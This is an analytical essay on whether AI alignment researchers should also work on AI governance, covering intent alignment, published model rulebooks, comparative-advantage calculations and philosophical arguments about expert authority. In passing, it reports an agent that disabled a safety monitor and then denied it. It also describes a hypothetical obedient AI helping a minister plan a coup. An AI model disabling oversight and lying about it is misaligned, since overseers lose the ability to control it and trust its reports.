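# Comparative-advantage arguments against technical AI researchers doing governance work

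## The dispute and the terms it uses

Technical alignment research is the branch of computer science that tries to make artificial-intelligence systems pursue the goals people give them. AI governance is the work of deciding, through laws, company rules and international agreements, who may build and use such systems and for what purposes. Machine-learning engineers do most of the alignment research, while lawyers, civil servants, diplomats and company policy staff do most of the governance. The dispute is over whether the engineers may leave governance to others. Critics say that an aligned system does good only if the people who control it use it well, that nobody reliably keeps those people in check, and that researchers who understand the technology should therefore help with governance.

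The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Values in science and AI alignment research*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, describes its steps. People rank several answers from a language model, typically by how helpful, harmless and honest they find them. Researchers use the rankings to train a second model that scores answers. They then repeatedly adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Whether this procedure works is an engineering question, but the dispute about governance begins with who chose the raters and whether "harmless" meant the right thing to them.

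### Intent alignment and what it leaves open

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, who once led the alignment team at OpenAI, gives the definition that most sharply separates the engineering from the rest. He calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The post uses only the word "aligned", but Christiano used the more specific label "intent alignment" in a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

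The definition concerns motive and leaves competence aside. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. An aligned system can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or make a moral mistake. Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow, because a broader one would include many more problems that he thought were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques.

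Alignment in this sense is a relation between an AI and H, where H can be any person or institution. The definition's only standard is what H wants. Christiano also describes the task as getting an AI to try to do "the right thing", which sounds like a moral standard, but in the same sentence he sets aside the problem of working out which thing is right.

Suppose an interior minister plans to stay in power after losing an election and has a capable AI system that is fully intent-aligned. On request, it drafts an emergency decree, searches phone records for the organisers most likely to call a general strike, and writes orders for the police units whose commanders seem loyal. The system did what the minister intended, so this is not an alignment failure, and better alignment would only have made it more useful to the minister. Alignment researchers chiefly worry that a misaligned system might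 pursue some goal of its own, which could turn out worse. A coup ordinarily needs the cooperation of many clerks and officers, some of whom may refuse, and an obedient AI system can replace part of that staff.

The case raises misuse questions, which are about what uses of a working AI system somebody should prevent, and how. Should the system refuse to compile the list of organisers? Should its maker monitor the ministry's account and close it? Should the law ban the sale of such systems to security services?

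It also raises legitimacy questions, which concern who may rightfully direct a powerful AI system and set its rules. The minister held office lawfully before the vote, and perhaps for some weeks after it, so one question is when the right to give the system orders lapsed, and another is who had the authority to declare that it had. If the manufacturer switches the system off, its right to do so is also in question, since no voter chose it. Legitimacy is separate from misuse, because a government with every right to direct a system may order unlawful surveillance with it, and a junta with no such right may use it to keep hospitals running.

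### How OpenAI's Model Spec divides the problem

A company that sells AI systems has to take some position on these questions, because its product must respond somehow when the minister types the request. OpenAI publishes its position in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It issued a new edition on 29 October 2026. The accompanying statement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models now need to understand human intentions and values where their instructions run out, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The new edition is based on five values, which are that a model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be truthful and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. Their order matters, and the company said in a passage that appears in Newsroom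 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that "[f]aithfulness to human intent is the foundation of this approach". OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build applications on its models give directions within them, and users give directions within what the developers allow.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), can be used for the wording of the limits, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the "red line" principles unchanged and the hierarchy of instructions essentially the same. Under the red lines, nobody should ever use the models to facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance",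 among other grave harms, and OpenAI commits not to allow their use for "eroding participation in civic processes". Top-level rules, which OpenAI calls root, come only from the Spec, and no developer or user can override them. OpenAI's own system-level instructions govern whatever the root rules do not cover, followed by instructions from developers and users.

OpenAI therefore supplements intent alignment with a short list of answers to misuse questions. It had reason to, because in 2025 it named "harmful instructions" as a separate category of risk, alongside misaligned goals and errors of execution, and the new edition keeps that category. The minister's request for a list of strike organisers plainly falls under the red lines, and a model that followed the Spec would refuse it. A request for a plan to replace senior election officials, with each step lawful, is harder to classify. It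 could be ordinary administration or the first step of the coup, and the red lines are worded too generally to settle which. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new edition is similarly that many of its worked examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

OpenAI has explained why it does not go further and train its models to judge what is good for society. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If the models weighed each instruction against the company's view of the social good, OpenAI writes, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October text has a similar warning, quoted by Mowshowitz, against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model may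 point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reconsider. That would do little in the case of the minister, who has thought it over and still wants the coup.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has written a broader duty to refuse into the constitution it publishes for its model Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks it to. This duty covers the minister's subtler plan better than a list of forbidden uses does, but it requires Claude to judge which concentrations of power are illegitimate.

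Neither company's approach settles who should write such rules. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that Anthropic's talk of constitutions and virtue risks obscuring who holds power over AI behaviour and who is accountable for it. At OpenAI, any employee may propose changes to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves them. The company also collects public comments and says it has made many changes in response, but it makes the final decision.

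The engineering is also unfinished. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that OpenAI had reported a failure of this kind a week before the October edition, when an agent it was running got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

### The complaint and the four replies

In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), Jessica Dai makes a pointed version of the critics' case. Dai grants that Christiano's definition makes alignment far more tractable, and calls the framing "deceptively convenient" for that reason. An operator may have bad intentions, and even when nobody does, the definition assumes a known and uncontested intention to align with, although people in a society want conflicting things. Researchers speak of what "we" want from AI, and Dai asks who "we" are. In 2023 the answer was a few private companies with products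 to sell, and Dai suspected that much alignment work was really product development.

Apart from the commercial suspicion, the complaint is that intent alignment makes a system serve its operator's ends, good or bad. How much good the research does therefore depends on who the operators turn out to be and what restrains them. Researchers who work only on intent alignment rely on others to take care of both. But the governance this requires may not exist, or may come too late or be too weak, so on this view the researchers should help create it.

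A defender of narrow research can accept the first two steps, since they follow almost directly from Christiano's definition. The disagreement is about whether anyone is handling misuse and legitimacy and, if nobody is, whether the duty falls on the people building the systems. The lack of anyone doing this work does not by itself establish who should do it.

Dung instead questions whether the narrow problem is as free of politics as it looks. The usual position is that alignment researchers make conditional claims about how to train a model to meet a given notion of harmlessness, and leave the choice of notion to others. Dung answers that researchers seldom write this way. In the abstracts of the empirical alignment studies Dung surveys, no assumption is marked as ethical, although whether a model has become "harmless" depends on what counts as harm. The sample is small, and Dung allows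 that only a full review of the literature could show how common the habit is. If it is common, researchers are already taking positions on contested values without saying so.

The critics do not all want the same remedy. Dai ends the essay by warning against relying on those who stand to gain most from AI, and points to the social sciences, civil society organizations and activist groups as having experience with political questions. Dai does not ask anyone to stop doing alignment research, or ask engineers to take charge of the political side.

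Defenders of the narrow focus have four replies. The argument from comparative advantage is that researchers who turn to governance give up more valuable work than policy specialists would to achieve the same result, so the specialists should do the governance work. The argument from standing is that skill in building AI systems doesn't give anyone the right to decide how a society will use them. The argument from technocratic overreach is that experts are themselves a danger when they settle political questions based on technical knowledge, without authorization or accountability. The last reply is that any acceptable way of governing AI will need systems that reliably do what their operators intend, so the technical work is worth doing whatever happens in governance.

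All four replies can support what one may call the division-of-labour defence, the claim that researchers may set governance aside because it is other people's job. Critics suspect that people often use this defence to avoid a burden and would reject the same reasoning if it gave them one. But one reply can fail while another holds. The argument from comparative advantage depends on people's skills and on how much work of each kind is already under way, so it could fail next year if those facts changed. The argument from standing would apply even to an engineer who was also the best policy analyst in the country.

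### Five forms of involvement

"Governance work" is too broad for a yes-or-no answer. A researcher can get involved in at least five ways, which require very different things of the researcher and of everyone else. Suppose the minister's country is debating a law before the election to stop AI systems from helping anyone seize power.

A researcher could build tools for the regulator. This is technical governance work, which means technical work, such as evaluations or verification methods, that makes rules enforceable. For example, the researcher could write several hundred test requests like the minister's for an inspector to run on each new model before it goes on sale. In March 2026, OpenAI released a similar tool, a set of test scenarios that measures how far its models comply with the Model Spec. OpenAI made it to check its own products, but a public inspector could use one like it to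 check a company.

Informing means telling legislators, officials or the public what AI systems can do and how well their safeguards work. A researcher might testify that a company's published rules describe the behaviour it is aiming for, and that its current models sometimes break them. The legislators would then decide what to do about it.

A researcher who advocates takes a side, for example by signing an open letter in favour of a ban on selling a technology to security services. Any citizen can sign such a letter, but a newspaper is more likely to print it if the signatories build the technology.

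A person or company can refuse to supply their work without taking a position on the law. For example, an engineer might decline to join the team adapting a model for the interior ministry, or resign over the project, or a company might turn down the contract.

Finally, researchers decide for others when they set a rule that binds people who had no say in it. A root-level rule in OpenAI's Model Spec is a current example, since it constrains every user and no user can change it. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the Spec, and research and engineering are among the departments that weigh in, so some technical staff already help decide for others as part of their ordinary jobs.

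These categories sometimes overlap. A witness who chooses which dangers to mention has begun to advocate. If one engineer refuses to build a system, the minister can hire another, but if the only company able to build it refuses, the company comes close to deciding the matter for the whole country.

Much of the dispute goes wrong because one side attacks or defends "involvement" as if it were a single activity. Even if engineers have no right to decide how a state may use AI, that does not mean they should refuse to tell a parliamentary committee what the state's new system can do. Similarly, the fact that a researcher would make a poor lobbyist is not a reason for them to accept the ministry's contract.

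## What comparative advantage does and does not imply

The argument from comparative advantage comes from the theory of international trade. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo gave an example in which England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs only 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it is better at both. Ricardo still concluded that Portugal should make wine and buy its cloth from England, because Portugal makes wine at a lower opportunity cost. Opportunity cost is what a producer gives up of one thing to make a unit of another. Portugal gives up about 0.9 units of cloth for each unit of wine, while England would give up 1.2, so Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine and England in cloth.

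The same reasoning applies to careers. Suppose that in a year an alignment researcher can produce either 10 units of technical work or 4 units of governance work, and a lawyer either 1 or 5. A unit is a fixed amount of useful output, perhaps a tested training method or a workable clause of a bill. For each unit of governance work, the researcher gives up 2.5 units of technical work and the lawyer only 0.2, so the lawyer should go into governance first. That would be true even if the lawyer produced only 3 units of governance work a year, fewer than the researcher, because the lawyer would still give up only a third of a technical unit for each one.

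With more people, the principle gives the order in which they should move into governance, starting with whoever gives up the least technical work per unit of governance. A researcher who could make 6 technical units or 4 governance units has an opportunity cost of 1.5 technical units per governance unit, and so should move after the lawyer but before more productive colleagues.

Ricardo's principle does not determine how many people should do governance work. That depends on marginal value, the good done by one more unit of a kind of work, given how much people are already doing. Those who argue that researchers should stick to technical work often leave this step out. They correctly observe that lawyers have the comparative advantage in governance and conclude that researchers should stay where they are, but that follows only if there are enough lawyers.

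### Ten researchers and one lawyer

If ten of these researchers do technical work and one of these lawyers does governance work, the group produces 100 technical units (T) and 5 governance units (G). The figures are invented to show which assumptions matter.

Suppose first that the total value is the sum T + G. Each researcher who moves removes 10 technical units and adds 4 governance units, so the total falls by 6 and nobody should move. Adding the two outputs treats them as substitutes, so a shortage of one does not matter if there is plenty of the other. It also gives all-or-nothing answers. If a governance unit were worth three technical units instead of one, all ten researchers should move.

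Now suppose that both kinds of work are necessary and that the value is the product T × G. An aligned system does little good if a minister planning a coup controls it, and a law about what AI systems may do is of little use if nobody can make the systems comply. If *m* researchers move to governance, the value is (100 − 10*m*) × (5 + 4*m*).

| Researchers who move | T | G | T × G |
|---|---|---|---|
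| 0 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 810 |
| 2 | 80 | 13 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 70 | 17 | 1,190 |
| 4 | 60 | 21 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |

Four researchers should move, although each is worse at governance than the lawyer and much better at technical work. At the start, an extra governance unit adds 100 to the total and an extra technical unit adds only 5. Each move narrows that gap, and a fifth would not raise the total. Everyone's comparative advantage is the same in both calculations, which differ only in how they combine the two outputs.

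The number of lawyers matters too. With eight lawyers, the group starts with 40 governance units and a value of 4,000. If one researcher moved to governance, the value would fall to 90 × 44, or 3,960, so all ten researchers should stay in technical work. Here the defenders' conclusion is right even though both kinds of work are necessary, because enough people are already doing governance.

The effect of AI systems that do research depends on whether they work by themselves or make researchers more productive. If they produce 100 technical units a year by themselves, nine researchers should move, for a value of 110 × 41, or 4,510, because technical work is now plentiful and each researcher who leaves still removes only 10 units of it. If AI instead doubles what each researcher produces, the group again starts with 200 technical units, but the best number to move is still four because each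 departure now removes 20 units. The higher opportunity cost exactly cancels the higher value of governance, whatever the multiple.

AI may also do governance work, such as drafting bills or summarising responses to a public consultation. If it added 40 governance units to the 100 technical ones, the best number of researchers to move into governance would fall from nine back to four. If it added only the governance units, nobody should move.

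Both formulas are simplifications. The product rule implies that alignment work is worthless without governance, but better alignment could do harm if the system belongs to the minister. Some technical work is also useful with hardly any governance, since a company has its own reasons to want a product that follows instructions.

### Is governance already staffed?

The case with eight lawyers shows that the defenders need evidence that enough people already work on governance. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the newest broad count, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on the technical side of AI safety and about 500 on the non-technical side, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the non-technical side grew from a third of the size of the technical side to five-sixths in three years.

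These figures are rough. The author listed organisations and made an "intuitive guess" for each after checking team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Readers thought the numbers for the largest companies were too small (the list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers and Google DeepMind 30). One reader suggested, based on how much the author had revised earlier totals, that the true technical figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

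An error of that size would change the conclusion. Under the product rule and the example's invented productivities, no researcher should move to governance if there are 600 researchers and 500 governance staff, though only by a small margin. If there are 900 researchers, about 140 should move. These results are too hypothetical to guide career decisions, but they show that the available headcounts are too imprecise to establish that governance has enough people.

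The 500 also do different kinds of work. The organisations that the count classes as advocacy groups have 79 staff in total, while the European Union's AI Office alone has 50. A separate count of the American field found a similar imbalance, with 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. The ratio fell to just under three when researchers were given some credit for the advocacy they do on the side. The count's author, who ran a small advocacy group, checked relevant organisations' public websites and LinkedIn. People with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement counted as advocates. The author divided managers and support staff between the two, and left out government employees, most professors, technical alignment staff and the ten people in the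 author's own group.

The author did not publish the list of names, so others cannot easily check the classification. Donors had also turned down the author's own organisation, which gave the author a stake in the result. Still, the reasoning behind the complaint is sound as far as it goes. Policy research mostly does good by making advocates more effective, so the product rule applies within governance too, and the value of the research depends on how many advocates there are to use it.

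People disagree about whether advocacy is scarcer than policy research. One widely read career adviser has argued that the main shortage is of good, concrete proposals, and that public support will grow anyway as AI systems become more powerful. Someone who agrees should want more policy researchers, including some with technical training.

The gap is much larger among new entrants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety during the year. Its best guess for governance fellowships is in the mid-hundreds. The research figure is several times the whole technical workforce in the 2025 count, and many of those fellows will struggle to find a job because organisations lack senior researchers to supervise them. One more beginner therefore adds less to technical work than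 the average researcher does. When a senior researcher leaves, the field loses their output and their supervision of several juniors, so the case for staying is much stronger for them.

In governance, the review found signs of demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge and for experienced political operators. Alignment researchers could join the first group fairly quickly but would have little chance of joining the second. The evidence is thin. The review's author was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field, and the most detailed public account of what governance employers want dated from 2023.

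### How fixed are people's skills?

In the example, every researcher who moves into governance produces 4 units of governance work a year from the first day. A newcomer would produce less at first. If researchers produced only 1 unit in their first year, and only that year counted, the best number to move would drop from four to two or three, and the gain from moving them would be small. Over ten years, one slow year would hardly matter. How much the slow start matters in practice depends on how soon the important decisions about AI will come.

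Short timelines do not simply favour staying, though. An essay on AI governance published by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research comes from things other than its findings. Researchers gain expertise and credibility, get to know officials, and train other people, which prepares them to advise when a decision comes up. The percentage is one person's rough judgment, but if it is even approximately right, someone who waits until governance is plainly urgent will lack most of what makes a governance specialist useful.

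Training cannot remove every obstacle. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and that work on American policy usually requires spending much of one's time in Washington. A machine-learning engineer from India who lives in London may have a low opportunity cost for governance work and still be ineligible for such a job.

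The two professions also overlap more than they do in the example. In 3,654 advertisements for AI safety jobs posted on one careers site between March 2023 and March 2026, research and policy were the most common pair of skills, and nearly half of the advertisements that listed policy skills also listed research skills. Some employers will have meant policy research, so the figures do not show how many wanted an engineer. Researchers who do technical governance work also keep much of their existing advantage.

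### Substitutes and complements

Which formula is more accurate depends on what the governance is for. The Future of Humanity Institute essay gives examples on both sides. If governments or companies slow a race to build more powerful AI, developers are under less pressure to cut corners and alignment researchers have more time, so the same level of safety takes less technical progress. Better alignment methods similarly make a race less dangerous. In this respect the two kinds of work are substitutes. They are complements when a technical advance makes an agreement possible, such as a way for one country to verify what another is doing with its AI systems. Knowing which competitive pressures are most dangerous can also help researchers choose what to work on.

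The essay's examples of substitution concern accidents, in which an AI system does something its developers did not want. Misuse is different because better intent alignment does not restrain the person operating the system. Other technical work can help, for example by making a model's safeguards harder to remove, but somebody must still decide what the safeguards should forbid and to whom they should apply. A researcher who fears misaligned AI far more than misuse can therefore reasonably treat the two fields as partial substitutes and choose the one where they would contribute most. A researcher who worries about both has to take the product rule more seriously, including its implication that a mediocre governance worker may add more than an excellent engineer.

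### What AI does to a researcher's opportunity cost

In the example, nine researchers should move if AI does technical work by itself, and four should move if AI makes each researcher more productive. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is doing both.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model had to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its best possible performance. Two human researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their results, and reached 0.97, at about $22 per hour of work. The best method worked well on mathematics and less well on coding.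 When Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave Claude agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, chose a method and data, trained a small model, tested it and tried again. Depending on the problem, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. On deception they averaged 85 per cent, against 20 per cent for proposals from six experienced human researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. A finding more relevant to opportunity cost is that the agents did no better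 when they started from the human researchers' ideas, so they may not need expert guidance on these tasks.

That looks like the case in which AI produces technical units by itself, except that someone had already defined each of these problems and built tests for it. Much alignment research consists of working out what to measure. In November, frmsaul (2026) argued in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that automating the measurable tasks would free human researchers to study how AI could cause harm, design new measures and interpret surprising results. If that human work is now the field's bottleneck, a researcher who is good at it has become more valuable to alignment, and the opportunity cost of moving to governance has risen. The opportunity cost has fallen for a researcher who mainly ran the kind of experiments that Claude now runs.

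Company-wide figures look more like AI multiplying human labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work in its research organisation for each workday of human labour. People still set priorities and chose which results to pursue, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic rates Claude as leading about a quarter of its research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese account of the same announcement, adds that the share was under 1 per cent in February and that Claude did none of the work with full autonomy. Claude itself did the rating. Both companies' figures cover all AI research, including work to make models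 more capable, so the share for alignment could be higher or lower.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that mistakes in automated alignment research are likely to be harder to find than human ones. The agents share training data and internal parameters, so many apparently separate results may contain the same error, and a company could conclude that a dangerous system is safe. Anthropic likewise expects that the main constraint on alignment research may shift from coming up with ideas to checking results. So for the next few years, automation probably gives junior researchers who run well-defined experiments less reason to stay in technical work, but gives more reason to the smaller number who can tell whether a result is sound.

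### Advice on choosing between the fields

Career advisers disagree about where technically able people should work, and the disagreement is mostly about marginal value. One essay, written when its author estimated that there were only 100 to 200 full-time technical safety researchers, urged ambitious people early in their careers to try technical research for at least a few months. It argued that policy work would be useful only if somebody solved the technical problem. The author had also noticed people avoiding technical work because others seemed cleverer at it, which they took to mean that their own comparative advantage must lie in policy discussions. The author replied that if technical work is more than ten times as valuable, even a small contribution to it can outweigh a policy contribution ten times the size.

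In May 2023 the same author withdrew the conclusion and advised most people starting out to try to contribute to governance through research, policy work or advocacy, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment or were a very strong fit for something else. The author still stood by much of the original reasoning, and changed the advice mainly because governance had come to seem more tractable and alignment less so.

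A later essay advises engineers against going into policy, arguing that they would give up their main comparative advantage to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field where progress is very hard. Only part of this argument is about comparative advantage. The rest is about the marginal value of one more person, and calling the field "crowded" can mislead. Many of the experienced operators in politics work on other subjects or for companies that oppose regulation, so their presence does not mean that anyone is doing the work the critics want done. The essay still supports contributing to governance through technical work. Its author doubts that technical safety work inside companies does much to change their incentives, and recommends building measurement tools that make regulation possible. The author has an interest in this advice, because their organisation builds such tools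 and was recruiting, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument.

Other advice puts personal fit ahead of any ranking of the fields. The adviser who saw a shortage of concrete proposals believes that being a great rather than a mediocre fit for a job matters more than most other differences between AI safety jobs, and suggests testing fit through short projects with quick feedback. If that is right, averages such as "10 technical units or 4 governance units" leave out most of what matters. A researcher who writes clearly, likes meetings and has grown tired of debugging may be one of the best candidates for a move to governance, even if a colleague in the same technical job should never switch.

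All of this advice is about full-time careers, in which a researcher gives up at least a year's research. The advocate who counted three researchers for every advocate argues that lobbying is best done full-time, because people who do it occasionally get little practice and make few contacts. But a researcher who spends two days preparing and delivering testimony to a parliamentary committee gives up less than 1 per cent of a year's technical output. If the testimony is about how a particular system behaves, and the researcher is one of the few people to have tested it, the researcher has the comparative advantage, because no lawyer could do the same job.

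## Whether engineers have the standing to decide misuse and legitimacy questions

A researcher who testifies to a parliamentary committee may understand the AI system better than anyone else in the room, but only the committee's members can vote on the bill. Standing is the right to take part in a decision or to make it, rather than the skill to make it well, so it doesn't depend on opportunity costs.

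### Legal, political and democratic standing

Legal standing is power given by a law or contract, such as a judge's power to strike down an emergency decree or an AI company manager's power to close a customer's account. Political standing means having a mandate or a constituency (people who look to someone to speak for them). A trade-union leader has it through the union's members, even if they are a small part of the public. Democratic standing is more demanding, because the people whom a decision binds must have authorized whoever makes it, directly or through representatives, and must be able to hold that person to account. An appointed regulator can have democratic standing without a constituency, because an elected parliament created the post and can change its powers.

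What standing an AI researcher has depends on the role in which the researcher acts.

| Role | Legal standing | Political standing | Democratic standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Whatever powers the employer delegates, and the right to resign | None, unless colleagues elect the researcher to represent them | None over users or the public |
| Citizen | The rights to vote, speak, petition and run for office | None, unless other people organise behind the researcher | An equal share in choosing who governs, but no power to decide alone |
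| Expert witness | The right, and sometimes the duty, to answer questions | None, unless an organisation sent the researcher | None, since the power to decide stays with the legislators |

An employee can have considerable legal power. OpenAI staff who help write the root-level rules of the Model Spec, for example, have the company's authority to restrict what every user can do. But the company's own power comes from owning the model and from its contracts with customers. Someone with no such contract, such as a strike organiser whom an interior minister wants to find, has no say in the company's rules but may go to prison if they are too loose.

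Researchers often move from reporting technical findings to making value judgments without noticing. An engineer who tells a committee that a safeguard fails one time in fifty is giving technical evidence. If the engineer adds that this is too often for police use, that is a citizen's opinion, and people with no technical training have just as much right to one.

### The argument and its premises

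According to this argument, decisions about misuse and legitimacy bind everyone, and binding decisions need authorization from the people they bind. Researchers' expertise does not give them that authorization, so they should not make these decisions.

The claim that such decisions bind everyone is too broad, so the argument is strongest where people cannot escape the decision and weak for much of what an AI company decides about its own product. If a small company's chatbot refuses to write insults, its customers can go elsewhere, and the company is no more governing them than a newspaper governs the people whose letters it rejects. But nobody can opt out of being searched if a rule allows the police to use AI to search phone records. A rule at one of the few companies that make the most capable models falls between these cases.

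The need for authorization is easier to defend. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) defends the idea that a law can bind even someone who dislikes it if it came from "procedures in which all of us had an equal say". Someone who disobeys such a law fails to respect the others as equals. People who disagree with a rule that a researcher wrote have no such reason to obey it, however sensible it is.

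### Estlund's expert/boss fallacy

Engineers may find it hardest to accept that expertise does not authorize them to decide, because at work they routinely defer to whoever knows most. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing best gives someone the right to rule, and he responds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but denies that this gives those people authority, by which he means the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by giving commands.

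Estlund points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, so patients' obedience to doctors doesn't show that expertise alone confers authority. Most citizens have never consented to the authority of their own government, and fewer still have consented to that of an AI laboratory. Without consent, an expert needs some other basis for authority, and Estlund uses religion to show why knowledge is not enough. If knowing the truth conferred the right to rule, believers in the true religion, whichever it is, could rule everyone who sincerely doubts it.

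Estlund argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but many mistaken ones do. So even genuine experts can lack authority, because others may reasonably doubt their expertise.

Suppose a team of AI researchers has correctly worked out which requests to a model would help a minister seize power. Reasonable, well-meaning people could still easily doubt the team's motives. A supporter of the minister's party may suspect it of political bias, and a competitor may suspect it of protecting its employer's sales.

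Knowledge still matters to Estlund. If fairness were all that mattered, flipping a coin would be as good as holding an election and much cheaper. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner whom a jury has convicted, even if the jailer knows that the jury was wrong. The verdict binds the jailer partly because evidence, testimony and cross-examination make a trial much better than chance at identifying the guilty. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for a similar reason. Such a procedure needs expert witnesses, so under Estlund's theory researchers have a good reason to testify but do not get to make the final decision.

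Estlund put the argument to the economist Bryan Caplan in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online Cato Unbound debate about whether economists should have more political power than other voters. Caplan was not persuaded, and replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Estlund's case doesn't rest on numbers, though, and in *On Bosses* (2006) Estlund agrees that majorities boss people too. Caplan's other objection, that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it, is harder to answer. Estlund leaves open exactly which views are qualified, and someone who sides with Caplan could try to disqualify voters who ignore the evidence.

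Two other arguments support much the same conclusion without relying on Estlund's test. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that political decisions often concern issues so complex that nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. This applies well to AI, where researchers can establish whether a user can remove a model's safeguards, but none of them has a track record of predicting what a police force will do with that model over ten years.

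*Authority and Expertise* allows that experts can have authority when obeying them makes up for other people's unreliability, but only if a policy of obedience doesn't create very similar problems. That condition is hard to meet for AI, because people who cannot judge how dangerous a system is will also struggle to judge which researcher to obey when several disagree.

### Florman's case for leaving such judgments to the law

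Engineers were arguing about their public role long before AI companies existed. Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer who worked in construction and wrote several books about the profession, thought society should not depend on engineers' private consciences to set its standards. In *Sampler*, a selection of passages from those books, he wanted engineers to be moral and to serve the public as they saw it. But he feared engineers, who had once put an unthinking faith in "efficiency" and "progress", would now do the same with "social responsibility".

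Florman's example is safety. An engineer can nearly always add another backup system, but it costs money. The engineer's job would be easier if citizens said safety mattered most, whatever the cost, but Florman observes that "the people do not say this". On this view, an engineer who insists on much more safety than the law requires is imposing a trade-off the public has not chosen. Florman also thought a system that relies on heroic individuals is "neither stable nor efficient", which is a reason to prefer rules that work when engineers are ordinary.

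Florman called engineers "relatively powerless", since they do not make the laws or control the money, and dismissed the technocratic elite as a myth. But a few hundred people at the leading AI companies now have much more influence than the engineers Florman had in mind. This makes the argument from standing more important, because authorization matters most for people who have power.

Florman (2007) had given up an old hope that engineers would help run the country. In *Facing Facts about the Engineering Profession*, he counted one engineer among the 540 members of the American Congress and decided that this was perhaps for the best. Thousands of engineers were already serving the public through government agencies, national academies and advocacy groups. But the essay also describes how the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote technical reports for Congress, closed in 1995 after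 a political fight and has had no funding since. Leaving a decision to the law is much less attractive when lawmakers have trouble getting the technical information they need to make it.

Writers on engineering ethics have mostly objected to the idea that an engineer's responsibility ends with the design. Van de Poel and Royakkers (2011), in *The Responsibilities of Engineers*, call this idea separatism, the view that engineers should supply the technical facts and leave value judgments to managers and politicians. Roger Boisjoly, who had warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, expressed a version of it a few months after the shuttle was lost, when he said that he had had his say and would never take away management's right to decide. Separatism can produce a "hired gun", an engineer who will carry out any assignment. Van de Poel and Royakkers's example is Wernher von Braun,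 who built rockets first for Nazi Germany and then for the United States, with some indifference to what either did with them.

But Van de Poel and Royakkers also reject rule by engineers, for reasons close to Estlund's. Engineers know what risks a technology carries but have no special knowledge of how much risk is acceptable. If they decide for other people on the assumption that they know better, they deny those people the right to shape their own lives. Van de Poel and Royakkers therefore largely agree with Florman about who should decide, but they expect engineers to do more about the consequences of their work than the separatist model requires.

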